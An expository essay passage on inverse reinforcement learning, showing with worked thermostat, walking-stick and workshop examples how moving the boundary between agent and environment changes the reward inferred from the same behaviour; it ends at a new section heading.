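# How the same behaviour yields different inferred values when the agent's boundary is moved

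## Inferring values from behaviour, and why an agent needs a boundary

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a score for outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the score, and so what the agent values. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal treatment of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skilled behaviour from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, when they infer a shopper's tastes from purchases.

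In an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an engineer scoring driving by hand would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It is easier to record people driving and infer the weights. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that weights used only for imitation just have to produce good driving, whereas weights used to understand a person's motives have to match what the person actually wants. Understanding motives is harder, and problems in drawing the agent's boundary do the most damage there.

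The agent in a driving record could be the driver, whose actions are turning the wheel and pressing the pedals. It could also be the driver and the car together, whose actions are changes of speed and lane. The reward that best explains the driving can differ between these two descriptions, even though both describe the same events on the road.

### From reward to behaviour and back

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. For a driver nearing a junction, the state might record the colour of the light and the car's speed, and the transition function would give the probability that braking now stops the car before the line. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the agent does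 in each state. A *reward* is a function that scores outcomes or actions and represents what the agent values. The scores add up over many steps, with later ones usually counting a little less.

A reward alone produces no behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward into a policy. The planner is a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skill, error and bias. If $p(R)$ equals the observed policy $\pi$, the planner and reward are a *compatible pair*.

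The simplest choice is a *perfect planner*, which always picks the policy with the highest expected reward. People don't manage this, so much of the literature uses a planner that is merely more likely to do better things than worse ones. Under noisy rationality (Boltzmann rationality is the other common name) the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

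Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 1. The agent takes the better one about 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time when $\beta = 3$. An observer can also use the formula to infer values from choices. If someone picks the first action 73% of the time and the observer assumes that $\beta = 1$, the observer infers that the first action is worth one point more to that person than the second.

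### What stays open once the agent is settled

Even with the planner known and no dispute about who the agent is, behaviour does not pin down a single reward. The zero reward, which scores everything at nothing, makes every policy optimal and so fits any record at all. Rescaling is the other familiar nuisance. If an observer adds a constant to every score, or multiplies all of them by the same positive number, a perfect planner's choices stay where they were. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare scores of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states with scores of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Subtract 1 and divide by 3 and the first becomes the second, which makes the difference one of units, like dollars and cents. Their remedy is a convention: the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. (Under noisy rationality, doubling the reward does change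 the policy, because the agent's choices become more reliable, but halving $\beta$ undoes the change. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't recover the scale either.)

Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial. They worry more about cases where the observed policy is optimal under two rewards that differ in substance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data. In an invented example, a child uses a sweet machine. Each press costs a coin, worth half a point to the child, and delivers a red or a blue sweet with equal chance. The child keeps pressing. One candidate reward gives 1 point for either colour, and another gives 2 for red and nothing for blue. Both average 1 point a press, so no amount of watching the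 child use this machine can tell them apart. If the machine delivered only blue sweets, the child should keep pressing under the first reward and stop under the second.

Observing an agent in new environments can therefore reveal things about its reward that more data from the same environment can't. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who is free to impose any transitions on a fixed set of states and actions can recover a perfect planner's reward, up to units, in a small number of experiments, unless that reward is constant. However, Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard planners, a reward inferred in one environment is safe to use there but carries no guarantee in an environment with even slightly different transitions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the planner is also unknown, every reward fits the observed policy under some planner.

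### Drawing the line

Amin and Singh's result requires fixed sets of states and actions, as does most work in the field. Skalse and Abate note in a footnote that the observer may or may not know the transition function but generally has to know the states and actions, because a policy maps states to actions. So before any inference starts, someone has already divided the system into agent and environment. This division is the *boundary*, and the *environment* is everything outside the boundary, including how those things respond to the agent's actions.

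Niels Bohr had a homely picture of the choice, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take from Oskar Klein's recollections of him. A person wields a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with, or as one more object in the world. (Abel and colleagues use the picture in support of a larger thesis, that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the observer's frame of reference.)

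Suppose the person is feeling their way along a dark path with the stick. If the boundary is at the hand, the observations are pressures on the palm and the actions are movements of the wrist. The environment model has to include the stick's length, how much it bends, and how fast it wears. If the boundary is moved out to the tip of the stick, the observations become contacts with the ground, the actions become taps of a certain force, and the environment is just the path. Person and stick now form a *composite agent*, the agent that results from enlarging the boundary to include something that was part of the environment.

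Moving the boundary also changes what the reward can depend on. In the standard formalism, a reward is a function of environment states and actions. When the boundary is at the hand, wear on the stick is part of the environment's state, so the reward can depend on it. The same wear is internal to the composite agent, so a standard reward for that agent cannot include it.

The same choice of boundary comes up in software. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that learn to play video games from the screen image. Programmers commonly shrink the image first, and this step can be counted as part of the program or part of the game. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. If the agent can tell A from B, the action has a value of 1 in A and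 0 in B. If something outside the agent makes them indistinguishable, the agent faces a single situation, in which the action has a value of 0.5. Moving the boundary can also change which policies are optimal. It doesn't change the average return of a fixed policy, because anyone can measure that by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Jiang starts from a known reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to find one, so this is a precedent for the effect on inferred values rather than a proof of it.

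Inferred values also depend on which options the observer assumes the agent had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations on small grid maps, wrong assumptions about the options were often harmless, with a median loss of zero for every type of error tested. Occasionally they were very harmful, and in the worst case the robot moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

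They treat the robot's inference as a mistake, and they are surely right about real shoppers. But we can also describe the same purchase with two different boundaries around the agent. If the shopper's attention is part of the environment, the agent met only one pack and bought it, which reveals almost nothing about its preferences over packaging. If attention is part of the agent, two packs were on offer, and a perfect planner that bought the more expensive one must prefer it.

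In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a person has no true boundary for even a careful observer to find. He imagines an AI that learns what its operator wants from keyboard input. A cat sometimes walks across the keys, so the programmers add a filter, which also discards some confusing but important input from the human. Voice recognition would work a bit better but would eventually run into similar trouble. Wentworth concludes that nothing in the world corresponds exactly to the human's output channel. If so, making the AI uncertain about where the channel lies doesn't help, because there is no right answer to be uncertain about.

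If an AI treats everything typed on a keyboard as one agent's behaviour, it has drawn the agent's boundary around both the operator and any cat that steps on the keys. If it also assumes that this agent plans perfectly, it has to find a reward under which typing the cat's row of semicolons was optimal.

One reader of the post objected that the real problem was the lack of a channel that nobody can tamper with. Another expected machine learning systems to pick up enough common sense to ignore the cat. The reply was that common sense doesn't help a system whose objective refers to the keyboard itself. The common-sense objection seems right about cats, but it is much less clear what common sense would imply for a thermostat that somebody set last winter and has since forgotten.

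### Comparing two boundaries

To find out what the boundary contributes to an inferred reward, an observer has to hold everything else as still as possible. The same steps work for a thermostat, a firm, a brain region or a machine with a switch:

1. Fix one record of events, and leave it alone from then on.
2. Assume a perfect planner throughout.
3. State the family of candidate rewards, leaving out the zero reward and fixing the scale.
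4. Under each boundary, find the reward in the family that best explains the record.
5. Describe a new situation and work out what each fitted reward favours there.

The walker with the stick can be a test case, again with invented numbers. At each kerb the walker can tap lightly, which detects the kerb nine times in ten, or tap hard, which always detects it but wears the stick down by one unit. The record contains only light taps.

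With the boundary at the hand, let the reward be one point for each kerb found, minus $w$ for each unit of wear. A light tap earns 0.9 on average and a hard tap earns $1 - w$, so a perfect planner taps lightly only if $w$ is at least 0.1. With the boundary at the tip, the reward can no longer penalise wear, so let it be one point for each kerb found, minus $c$ for each hard blow to the ground. The arithmetic is the same, and $c$ must be at least 0.1. Under the first reward the walker is sparing the stick, whereas under the second the walker and stick, treated as one agent, dislike hitting the ground hard.

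If the path is resurfaced with rubber, hard taps still find every kerb but no longer cause wear. The first reward then favours hard taps, by 1 to 0.9, while the second still favours light ones (setting aside an exact tie at $c = 0.1$). The record fixed only a range for each weight, which is the ordinary ambiguity again, but every value in that range leads to the same choice on rubber.

The difference in inferred values depends partly on the family of rewards the observer chooses, as well as on the boundary. The boundary determines which explanations are available, and the observer then picks a family from among them. An observer who draws the line at the hand can still penalise hard blows, since that penalty is available under both boundaries, but a penalty on wear is available under only one. Step 3 requires the observer to state the family openly because an observer who changed it along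 with the boundary, without saying so, could get almost any difference they liked.

The planner stays fixed for a similar reason. If the observer could call the walker clumsy under one boundary and expert under the other, a change in the inferred reward might come from the change in assumed skill. That would confuse *planner freedom* (the choice among planners that fit the same policy, each with its own reward) with *boundary freedom* (the choice among boundaries that fit the same record of events, each with its own policy and reward). When the record and the planner are both fixed, any change in the inferred reward comes from the boundary and what changes with it: the observations, the actions, the environment model and the terms a reward can use.

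Perfect planning is still not a good description of people. Skalse and Abate prove that inference based on it is not robust to any misspecification of the planner, so such inference would be a poor way to learn a real walker's values from real taps. The comparison uses perfect planning as an experimental control.

Calling the planner "fixed" means that its rule, "pick the policy with the highest expected reward", stays the same while the environment in which it applies that rule changes with the boundary. This requires treating the environment as separate from the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) instead counts the transition function as part of the model that links reward to policy, so under its definition, moving the boundary also changes the planner.

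## A person and a thermostat

A heated house is a harder case than the walker's stick because both the person and the thermostat could be said to decide how warm the rooms get. In this invented example, outdoor temperatures of -10, 0 and 10 °C are equally common through the winter. The person set the dial to 20 °C in the autumn and hasn't touched it since.

The thermostat supplies nine units of heat for every degree by which the room falls short of the dial, where one unit keeps the room one degree warmer than the air outside. A device like this never quite reaches its setting in cold weather, because at the setting it would supply no heat at all. The room settles where the heat coming in matches the heat leaking out:

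$$\text{indoor} = 0.9 \times \text{dial} + 0.1 \times \text{outdoor}$$

With the dial at 20, the whole record is three kinds of day:

| Outdoor (°C) | Indoor (°C) | Heat supplied (indoor minus outdoor) |
|---|---|---|
| -10 | 17 | 27 |
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 |

The candidate rewards all have the same form:

$$R = -(\text{indoor} - \text{ideal})^2 - k \times \text{heat}^2$$

The squared difference is discomfort. The number $k \ge 0$ measures how much the agent minds using fuel. Discomfort always has a weight of one, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward from the family.

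### One record, three agents

Suppose the person and the thermostat together are the agent. This composite agent observes the outdoor temperature each day and chooses how much heat to supply. Indoor temperature is outdoor temperature plus heat, so a perfect planner picks the heat at which one more unit would gain as much in comfort as it costs in fuel:

$$\text{heat} = \frac{\text{ideal} - \text{outdoor}}{1 + k}$$

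On the day at 0 °C the heat was 18, so $18(1+k) = \text{ideal}$. On the day at -10 °C it was 27, so $27(1+k) = \text{ideal} + 10$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $9(1+k) = 10$, so $k = 1/9$ and the ideal is 20. These values also give the correct heat for the day at 10 °C, which was not used to find them, since $(20 - 10)/(10/9) = 9$. No other member of the family fits all three days.

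The composite agent therefore looks like somebody who wants 20 °C but economises on fuel, more so when it's cold outside. That is a sensible trade-off, but nobody in the house need have considered it. The $1/9$ is the reciprocal of the thermostat's nine units per degree. If an engineer fitted a thermostat that supplied 19 units per degree, the same derivation would give $k = 1/19$, and the household would seem to have become less thrifty.

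Now put the thermostat outside the boundary. The person is the agent, the only action is to set the dial once for the season, and the thermostat's law is part of the environment. The heat on any day is $0.9 \times (\text{dial} - \text{outdoor})$. The person can't respond to individual days, so only the average matters, and the average outdoor temperature is 0. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

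$$0.9 \times \text{dial} \times (1 + k) = \text{ideal}$$

With the dial at 20, this becomes $\text{ideal} = 18 + 18k$. One choice gives one equation in two unknowns, which defines a line, and every reward on that line fits the choice perfectly. The simplest has no fuel term. Under it, the person wants 18 °C, doesn't care about fuel, and turns the dial to 20 because they know the room will average 18.

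The composite agent's reward is on this line too, since $18 + 18/9 = 20$. Moving the boundary has therefore removed the evidence for the thrifty reading of the person without refuting it, and an observer who prefers simple rewards now infers a different one. An observer who was sure that everybody minds the fuel bill a little would pick a different point on the line. At $k = 1$ the ideal is 36 °C, which describes somebody who wants a very hot room but strongly dislikes paying for the fuel.

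The inferred ideal also depends on what the person believes about the thermostat. If they think that a dial at 20 delivers 20 °C in any weather, the equation becomes $\text{ideal} = 20 + 20k$, and the simplest fit gives an ideal of 20. Moving the boundary doesn't cause that change, so a fair comparison has to keep the person's beliefs fixed. In this example, the person knows the law.

The remaining candidate is the thermostat alone, with the boundary at its casing. It receives the dial reading and the room temperature, and its action is to supply heat. Because the dial never moved during the winter, a reward with an ideal of 20 and a reward whose ideal is whatever the dial reads fit the record equally well. The device's law separates them. If someone turned the dial to 22 on a day at 0 °C, the thermostat would supply 19.8 units, which is exactly right for an ideal of 22 with $k = 1/9$. With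 an ideal fixed at 20 it would have stayed at 18 units. So the thermostat's ideal is the dial reading. (This stretches the family of rewards, since the ideal is now something the agent observes. The stretch is available because the dial is outside the casing. For the composite agent the dial is an internal part, like the wear on the walker's stick.)

### When heat is free

Suppose the landlord installs a new system that can hold any temperature exactly and is free to run. The fuel term then drops out, and the composite agent's reward is highest at 20 °C every day, while the simplest reward that fits the person's behaviour is highest at 18 °C. An installer who had to set the temperature from the old record would choose 20 °C or 18 °C depending on where they had drawn the agent's boundary.

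The two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If the person really wants 18 and doesn't care about fuel, they lost an average of two thirds of a point a day with the old thermostat, because the room was a degree off on two days out of three. They lose four points a day at a steady 20, so the free heating has made them worse off. If their ideal is 20 and $k = 1/9$, they lost about 47 points a day with the old system, mostly because of fuel, and they lose four at a steady 18, so they're chilly but still far better off than before.

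The composite agent's fit also predicts the wrong temperatures if heat becomes free and nobody touches the dial. With the old thermostat, the room will still settle at 17, 18 and 19, whereas a thrifty planner with no reason to save heat would warm it to 20. The person's use of the dial could reveal more. With free heat, someone who wants 18 leaves the dial where it is, and someone who wants 20 turns it up to about 22.2 so that the room averages 20.

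### A dial the person could have moved

The boundary doesn't always make this much difference. Suppose the person knows the thermostat's law, sees the outdoor temperature every morning, and can reset the dial daily, but leaves it at 20 all winter. The record of events is the same as before, but the person now chooses each day to leave the dial alone.

Someone who wanted 18 °C and ignored fuel would have used that freedom. They would have set the dial to about 21.1 on days at -10 °C, 20 on days at 0 °C, and 18.9 on days at 10 °C, and the room would have been at 18 throughout. In general, the best dial setting for a given day satisfies

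$$0.9(1+k) \times \text{dial} = \text{ideal} + (0.9k - 0.1) \times \text{outdoor}$$

The dial stays put while the weather changes only if the outdoor temperature drops out, so $0.9k = 0.1$ and $k = 1/9$. The ideal is then 20. This is the same reward as the composite agent's. Moving the boundary has made no difference because the person alone can now bring about any pattern of heating that the composite agent can, with the same information.

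This depends heavily on perfect planning and on the family of rewards. Real people leave dials alone because getting up is a nuisance, and no reward in the family accounts for that. If the weather varies randomly from day to day, and each trip to the dial takes more than one point off the person's reward, then someone who wants 18 and ignores fuel should also leave the dial at 20. The observer would then mistake their reluctance to get up for a wish to save fuel.

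### Tolerance, or a dislike of switching

Many household thermostats can only turn the heater on or off, so they can't supply nine units per degree or any other graded amount. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it was. The range in which it does nothing, called its dead band, keeps the heater from repeatedly switching on and off.

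With the dial at 20, the room's temperature now varies between 19 and 21. At exactly 20, the heater is on when the room is warming and off when it is cooling. An observer who treats the person, thermostat and heater as a composite agent has to find a reward that makes this behaviour worthwhile, and there are at least two such rewards.

One is tolerance: the agent is equally happy anywhere from 19 to 21 and dislikes everything outside that range. The other keeps an ideal of exactly 20 and adds a dislike of switching. Suppose the room warms or cools at a steady $r$ degrees an hour, the band extends $b$ degrees either side of 20, and each switch costs $s$ points. Average discomfort is $b^2/3$, and there are $r/2b$ switches an hour, so the hourly cost is

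$$\frac{b^2}{3} + \frac{s\,r}{2b}$$

This is lowest when $s = 4b^3/3r$. For a band of one degree either side and a drift of one degree an hour, the inferred dislike is 4/3 of a point per switch.

If builders then insulate the house enough to halve the drift, the thermostat keeps its one-degree band and the inferred dislike of switching doubles to 8/3. Insulation is unlikely to make a household dislike switching twice as much, so the number seems to reflect the hardware. The manufacturer may well have wanted to spare the heater, but that preference is included in the household's inferred reward because the thermostat is inside the boundary.

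The two rewards also lead to different choices with new equipment. Given a heater that can hold any temperature without switching, the tolerant agent is indifferent among temperatures from 19 to 21, while the agent that dislikes switching chooses 20. When the person alone is the agent, neither conclusion follows, because the person had no influence over the band.

### McCarthy and Dennett on what a thermostat wants

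Thermostats have been a stock example in the philosophy of mind for decades. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defended ascribing beliefs to them, and said he did so partly as a provocation. He granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. His simplest version gives the device three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, "The room should be ok". A slightly richer version gives it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He thought it unclear which version is better.

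The richer version has an advantage for inferring values because it makes the effect of turning the dial explicit. The thermostat acquires a new belief about what the temperature should be but keeps its goal of matching that temperature. This corresponds to a reward whose ideal is the dial reading. The simpler version leaves the set temperature implicit in the word "OK", so an observer who saw only one winter could easily conclude that OK always means 20 °C.

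In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. "Going along with the gag", he is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. One of the beliefs is that the boiler is on or off, whereas McCarthy grants his thermostat no belief about whether the heat is on. Part of this disagreement may depend on where the on-off state is stored. The thermostat needn't keep track of the state if the furnace holds it until the next message arrives, but if the latch is in the thermostat's casing, something inside the device does correspond to the boiler's being on.

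Dennett then withdraws most of this. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its mechanism supports only something like "make A more F by doing K", and the same mechanism, wired to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about a particular boiler because someone attached it to that boiler. On that account, an observer who draws the boundary tightly around the mechanism can't even tell that the thermostat's ideal is a temperature, because that information is in the wiring outside the boundary.

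Dennett next imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can spot shivering occupants and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold. It chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same internal organisation could do, until the observer is practically forced into one interpretation, though he says never in principle. In the constructed house, only three room temperatures support attributing thrift to the composite agent, and the thermostat's droop explains them just as well. The case for thrift would be much stronger if the household also shopped around for fuel and sealed the windows.

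McCarthy hoped that ambiguity would be rare. He compared attributing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short, and he doubted that systems of practical interest would have radically different attributions that were equally good. Dennett likewise thinks that such rivals matter in theory but are negligible in practice for human beings. Both are probably right about a person one has known for years. But a thermostat dial that somebody set once in October provides very little evidence, like a very short cryptogram, and a person who does nothing else is hardly more informative than Dennett's lectern, which one can credit with a desire to stay where it is. McCarthy's formal definition also takes the machine as given before any beliefs are assessed, so his optimism covers rival attributions to one machine. Here the observer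 is still deciding what the machine is.

McCarthy's own heating system shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water, and another kept the water hot. One day it was too hot upstairs, and McCarthy wondered which thermostat had a false belief. None did; a controller had tried to shut off the water, but the valve was stuck. If the valve counts as part of the agent, the agent kept heating the upstairs when it was already too hot, and if we assume it planned perfectly, we must infer that it liked the upstairs that way. If the valve is outside the agent, the controller wanted less heat but couldn't get it. The family shut the whole system down until the house had cooled, which favours the second reading.

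McCarthy also asks about a thermostat after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever has to repair it. This description again works only if the furnace is outside the boundary. If the boundary includes the furnace, the combined system supplies no heat however cold the room gets, and the obvious reward to infer is one that is indifferent to the cold. Abel and colleagues give a matching example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, which an observer can describe as having exactly that goal.

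*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that would exclude some of these attributions. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food gives them a common explanation. A simple thermostat closes one switch in response to one kind of cue, so a mechanical account already explains everything that a desire for 65 °F would. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, similarly place the thermostat on the borderline, because describing it as a mechanism is about as simple as describing it as an agent.

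The unity condition seems a good reason not to worry about what thermostats want for their own sake. It helps less with the composite agent, because a person plus a thermostat can easily do enough varied things to satisfy the condition, and the fitted reward will still include the thermostat's droop.

### What people do with real thermostats

Internet-connected thermostats record settings and room temperatures every few minutes, so researchers now have real records like the invented one for the constructed house. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats whose owners had agreed to share it. They concentrated on about 1,400 homes with a single occupant, because in a larger household the "person" adjusting the thermostat is several people, whose behaviour would have to be separated.

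Kane and Sharma treat a manual change of the thermostat setting as a sign of discomfort. They use the size of the change to measure how uncomfortable the person was, and the time since the previous change to measure how long the person put up with it. On average, people made a change of 2 °F after about 30 minutes and one of 8 °F after about 15. Kane and Sharma conclude that greater discomfort drives people to act sooner.

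The method assumes that people at home adjust the thermostat to get comfortable, based on the finding that about 60% of manual changes increased energy use. Some of the people who made the other 40% or so may have been too warm, but some may have been saving money, and the method counts both as discomfort.

A large turn of the dial is ambiguous too. Some people think a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the room faster. It doesn't with an ordinary on-off heater. Someone who believes this and turns the dial to 80 °F may want 72 °F quickly. Kane and Sharma looked for signs of this valve theory. About 20% of users made more than one further change in a row after an initial one, which they take as a trace of it. Another 52% made exactly one, and about 28% made none within the hour. More than half of all manual changes replaced a setting the same user had chosen earlier,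 so people were often correcting themselves. If people in a hurry both act early and turn the dial too far, that could explain some of the link between large changes and short waits. The study can't be used to measure how much, because it had no surveys and no sensors on the occupants.

Some electricity companies pay customers for permission to change their thermostat settings when demand is high. Kane and Sharma cite a pilot scheme in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which up to 30% of participants overrode the change or opted out during eight-hour events, compared with 10% during three-hour events. They also note that people may turn the heat up beforehand to get round the cut. An observer who took the thermostat setting as the person's ideal temperature would then infer that the person prefers a warmer room just before each event.

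*CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for managing energy use in groups of buildings, includes a model of when occupants override their thermostats. It sorts occupants by the indoor temperatures at which they tend to step in, and then fits a curve for each type:

$$P(\text{override}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bT)}}$$

Here $T$ is the indoor temperature, and in winter $b$ should be negative, since people turn the heat up when they're cold. With only two actions available, the noisy-rationality formula gives a curve of the same shape, so one can read $a + bT$ as $\beta$ times how much better overriding is than doing nothing. The curve doesn't show the person's ideal temperature. With invented values of $a = 34$ and $b = -2$, for example, the chance of an override is 88% at 16 °C, 50% at 17 °C and 12% at 18 °C. At 17 °C the cold is as annoying as the trip to the thermostat, so the person would presumably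 like a higher temperature best.

The best evidence on how differently a device and its owner can behave comes from two randomised field experiments in California, reported in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers offered a free, professionally installed smart thermostat to about half of 1,385 volunteer households and left the rest with what they had. About 73% of the households offered one got a working installation. The researchers tracked energy use in all the households for 18 months, using more than 16 million hourly electricity readings.

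Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The estimated effects were a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. To find out why, Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million logged events from 372 of the homes with the new device. The average programmed schedule was in line with official advice on saving energy, but households overrode their schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with a less efficient setting.

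An observer who saw only the schedules would infer that the household was fairly thrifty, while one who saw only the overrides would infer that it cared more about comfort. The meter records the combined behaviour of household and thermostat, and its readings are on average much like those from households with old thermostats. The overrides don't necessarily reveal what people really want any better than the schedules do, since people can have good reasons for committing themselves to a cool house on Sunday and bad ones for turning up the heat on Tuesday night. The log also doesn't record who pressed the button, and in some homes one person may set the schedule and another override it. Brandon and colleagues could reproduce the engineers' predictions when they singled out the households with efficient settings, but they caution against reading that comparison as causal because those households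 were self-selected.

*Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* (2026) uses the ecobee data to study how households responded to an emergency request to save energy. It gives two reasons the results may not generalise to other homes. People who volunteer their data may also be readier than most to help in an emergency, and a smart thermostat may make it easier to comply than an ordinary one would. If the thermostat does make it easier, two households with the same concern for the public good could respond differently because only one has a smart thermostat. An observer who treats each household and its thermostat as a single agent would then credit the household with the smart thermostat with more public spirit.

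## A worker inside a firm

The people in a firm have preferences of their own, so if an observer treats the firm as one agent and infers a reward for it, we can check that reward against the rewards of the people who work there. We can't check the preferences inferred for a household against its thermostat's in the same way, because a thermostat has none.

In this invented example, a workshop has one owner and one worker. Each month the owner sees the market price of the product and sets a piece rate, which is a payment for each unit made. The worker sees the rate and decides how much to make, and the owner sells all of it. The record contains three kinds of month:

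| Product price | Piece rate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 6 | 3 | 30 |
| 8 | 4 | 40 |

The candidate rewards all have the same form:

$$R = \text{money} - k \times \text{output}^2$$

Money is the amount paid to the agent from outside its boundary, minus the amount it pays out. The number $k \ge 0$ measures how much the agent minds the effort of production. Output is squared because the last units produced in a long day are the hardest. Money always has a weight of one, as discomfort did in the thermostat example.

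### Three boundaries around the workshop

Suppose the worker alone is the agent. The worker observes the piece rate and chooses an output, and the owner and the market are environment. A perfect planner keeps producing until the rate for one more unit equals its cost in effort, so $\text{rate} = 2k \times \text{output}$. A rate of 2 went with an output of 20, so $k = 1/20$ and the reward is

$$\text{wage} \times \text{output} - \frac{\text{output}^2}{20}$$

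where the wage is the piece rate. Under this reward the best output is ten times the rate, which also gives the 30 and 40 in the other two rows.

Now let the owner be the agent, with the worker as part of the environment. The owner observes the price, chooses the rate, and knows that output will be ten times the rate. Profit is therefore

$$(\text{price} - \text{rate}) \times 10 \times \text{rate}$$

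Its derivative with respect to the rate is $10 \times \text{price} - 20 \times \text{rate}$, which is zero when the rate is half the price. The owner paid half the price in all three rows, so $k = 0$ fits exactly, and any larger $k$ would imply a lower rate. The owner wants profit and doesn't mind the effort, which the worker makes. The worker's dislike of effort, which was a term in the reward under the first boundary, is now part of the environment.

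The last boundary takes in both people. This composite agent observes the price and chooses an output. Wages are an internal transfer, because the money goes from one part of the agent to another, so they drop out of the reward. What remains is revenue minus effort, and a perfect planner sets $\text{price} = 2k \times \text{output}$. With a price of 4 and an output of 20, $k = 1/10$:

$$\text{price} \times \text{output} - \frac{\text{output}^2}{10}$$

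This also fits the other two rows, but it makes the cost of effort twice as high for the firm as for the worker, even though only the worker makes any effort.

The extra cost is the worker's pay. To get an output of $q$, the owner has to offer a rate of $q/10$, so the wage bill is $q^2/10$, which equals the penalty in the whole firm's reward. The reward fitted to the whole firm is therefore the owner's profit as a function of output. Half of the wage bill compensates the worker for effort, and the other half is the worker's net gain.

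An observer who already knows what effort costs the worker could reasonably refuse to believe that the cost doubles when the boundary moves. They would give the firm its members' joint surplus as its reward:

$$\text{price} \times \text{output} - \frac{\text{output}^2}{20}$$

The members' combined surplus is highest when output is ten times the price, which means outputs of 40, 60 and 80 at prices of 4, 6 and 8. The workshop produced half as much each time, and its members got exactly three quarters of the surplus they could have had. On this reading, the firm has the reward one would expect, which is its members' combined surplus, but pursues it badly. This avoids attributing a strange reward to the firm, but it requires dropping the assumption that the firm plans perfectly.

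Both readings of the whole firm fit the record. If the "bad" planner always stops at half the best output, both also correctly predict an output of 50 when the price rises to 10. But at a price of 6, a consultant would advise leaving output at 30 under the first reward and doubling it under the second.

### A minimum piece rate

Suppose the government sets a minimum piece rate of 4 while the product price is 6. The owner's profit falls as the rate rises above 3, so the owner pays the minimum. At that rate, the worker's reward predicts an output of 40. Limiting the worker to 30 units wouldn't help the owner, who still makes 2 on every unit. The whole firm's fitted reward predicts 30, because the price hasn't changed and the law affects only a payment inside the boundary.

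If the two people follow the rewards fitted to them individually, the results at a price of 6 are:

| | Before the minimum | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 30 | 40 |
| Owner's profit | 90 | 80 |
| Worker's pay minus cost of effort | 45 | 80 |
| Joint surplus | 135 | 160 |
| Whole firm's fitted reward | 90 | 80 |

An official who judged the law by the whole firm's fitted reward would conclude that it had left the firm 10 worse off, even though the two people in the firm are 25 better off between them. The official would miss the worker's gain because the fitted reward counts it as a cost of effort.

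(The law raises output only because this owner has no competitors for the worker's labour, a situation economists call monopsony. If other workshops had been bidding for the worker, the rate would probably have been higher to begin with, and a legal minimum could have had quite different effects.)

Someone who prefers the whole-firm boundary could object that this test is unfair. The law regulates dealings between two parts of the composite agent, so it changes the agent itself, and a changed agent shouldn't be expected to behave as before. The objection has some merit. A tax of 2 on each unit sold is a change outside the boundary, and it doesn't make the prediction fail. The price net of tax falls to 4, and all three fitted rewards give an output of 20. But to know in advance that the tax is harmless to the prediction and the minimum rate isn't, the observer has to know that there are two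 people inside the firm and how one pays the other.

### Whether a firm has an objective

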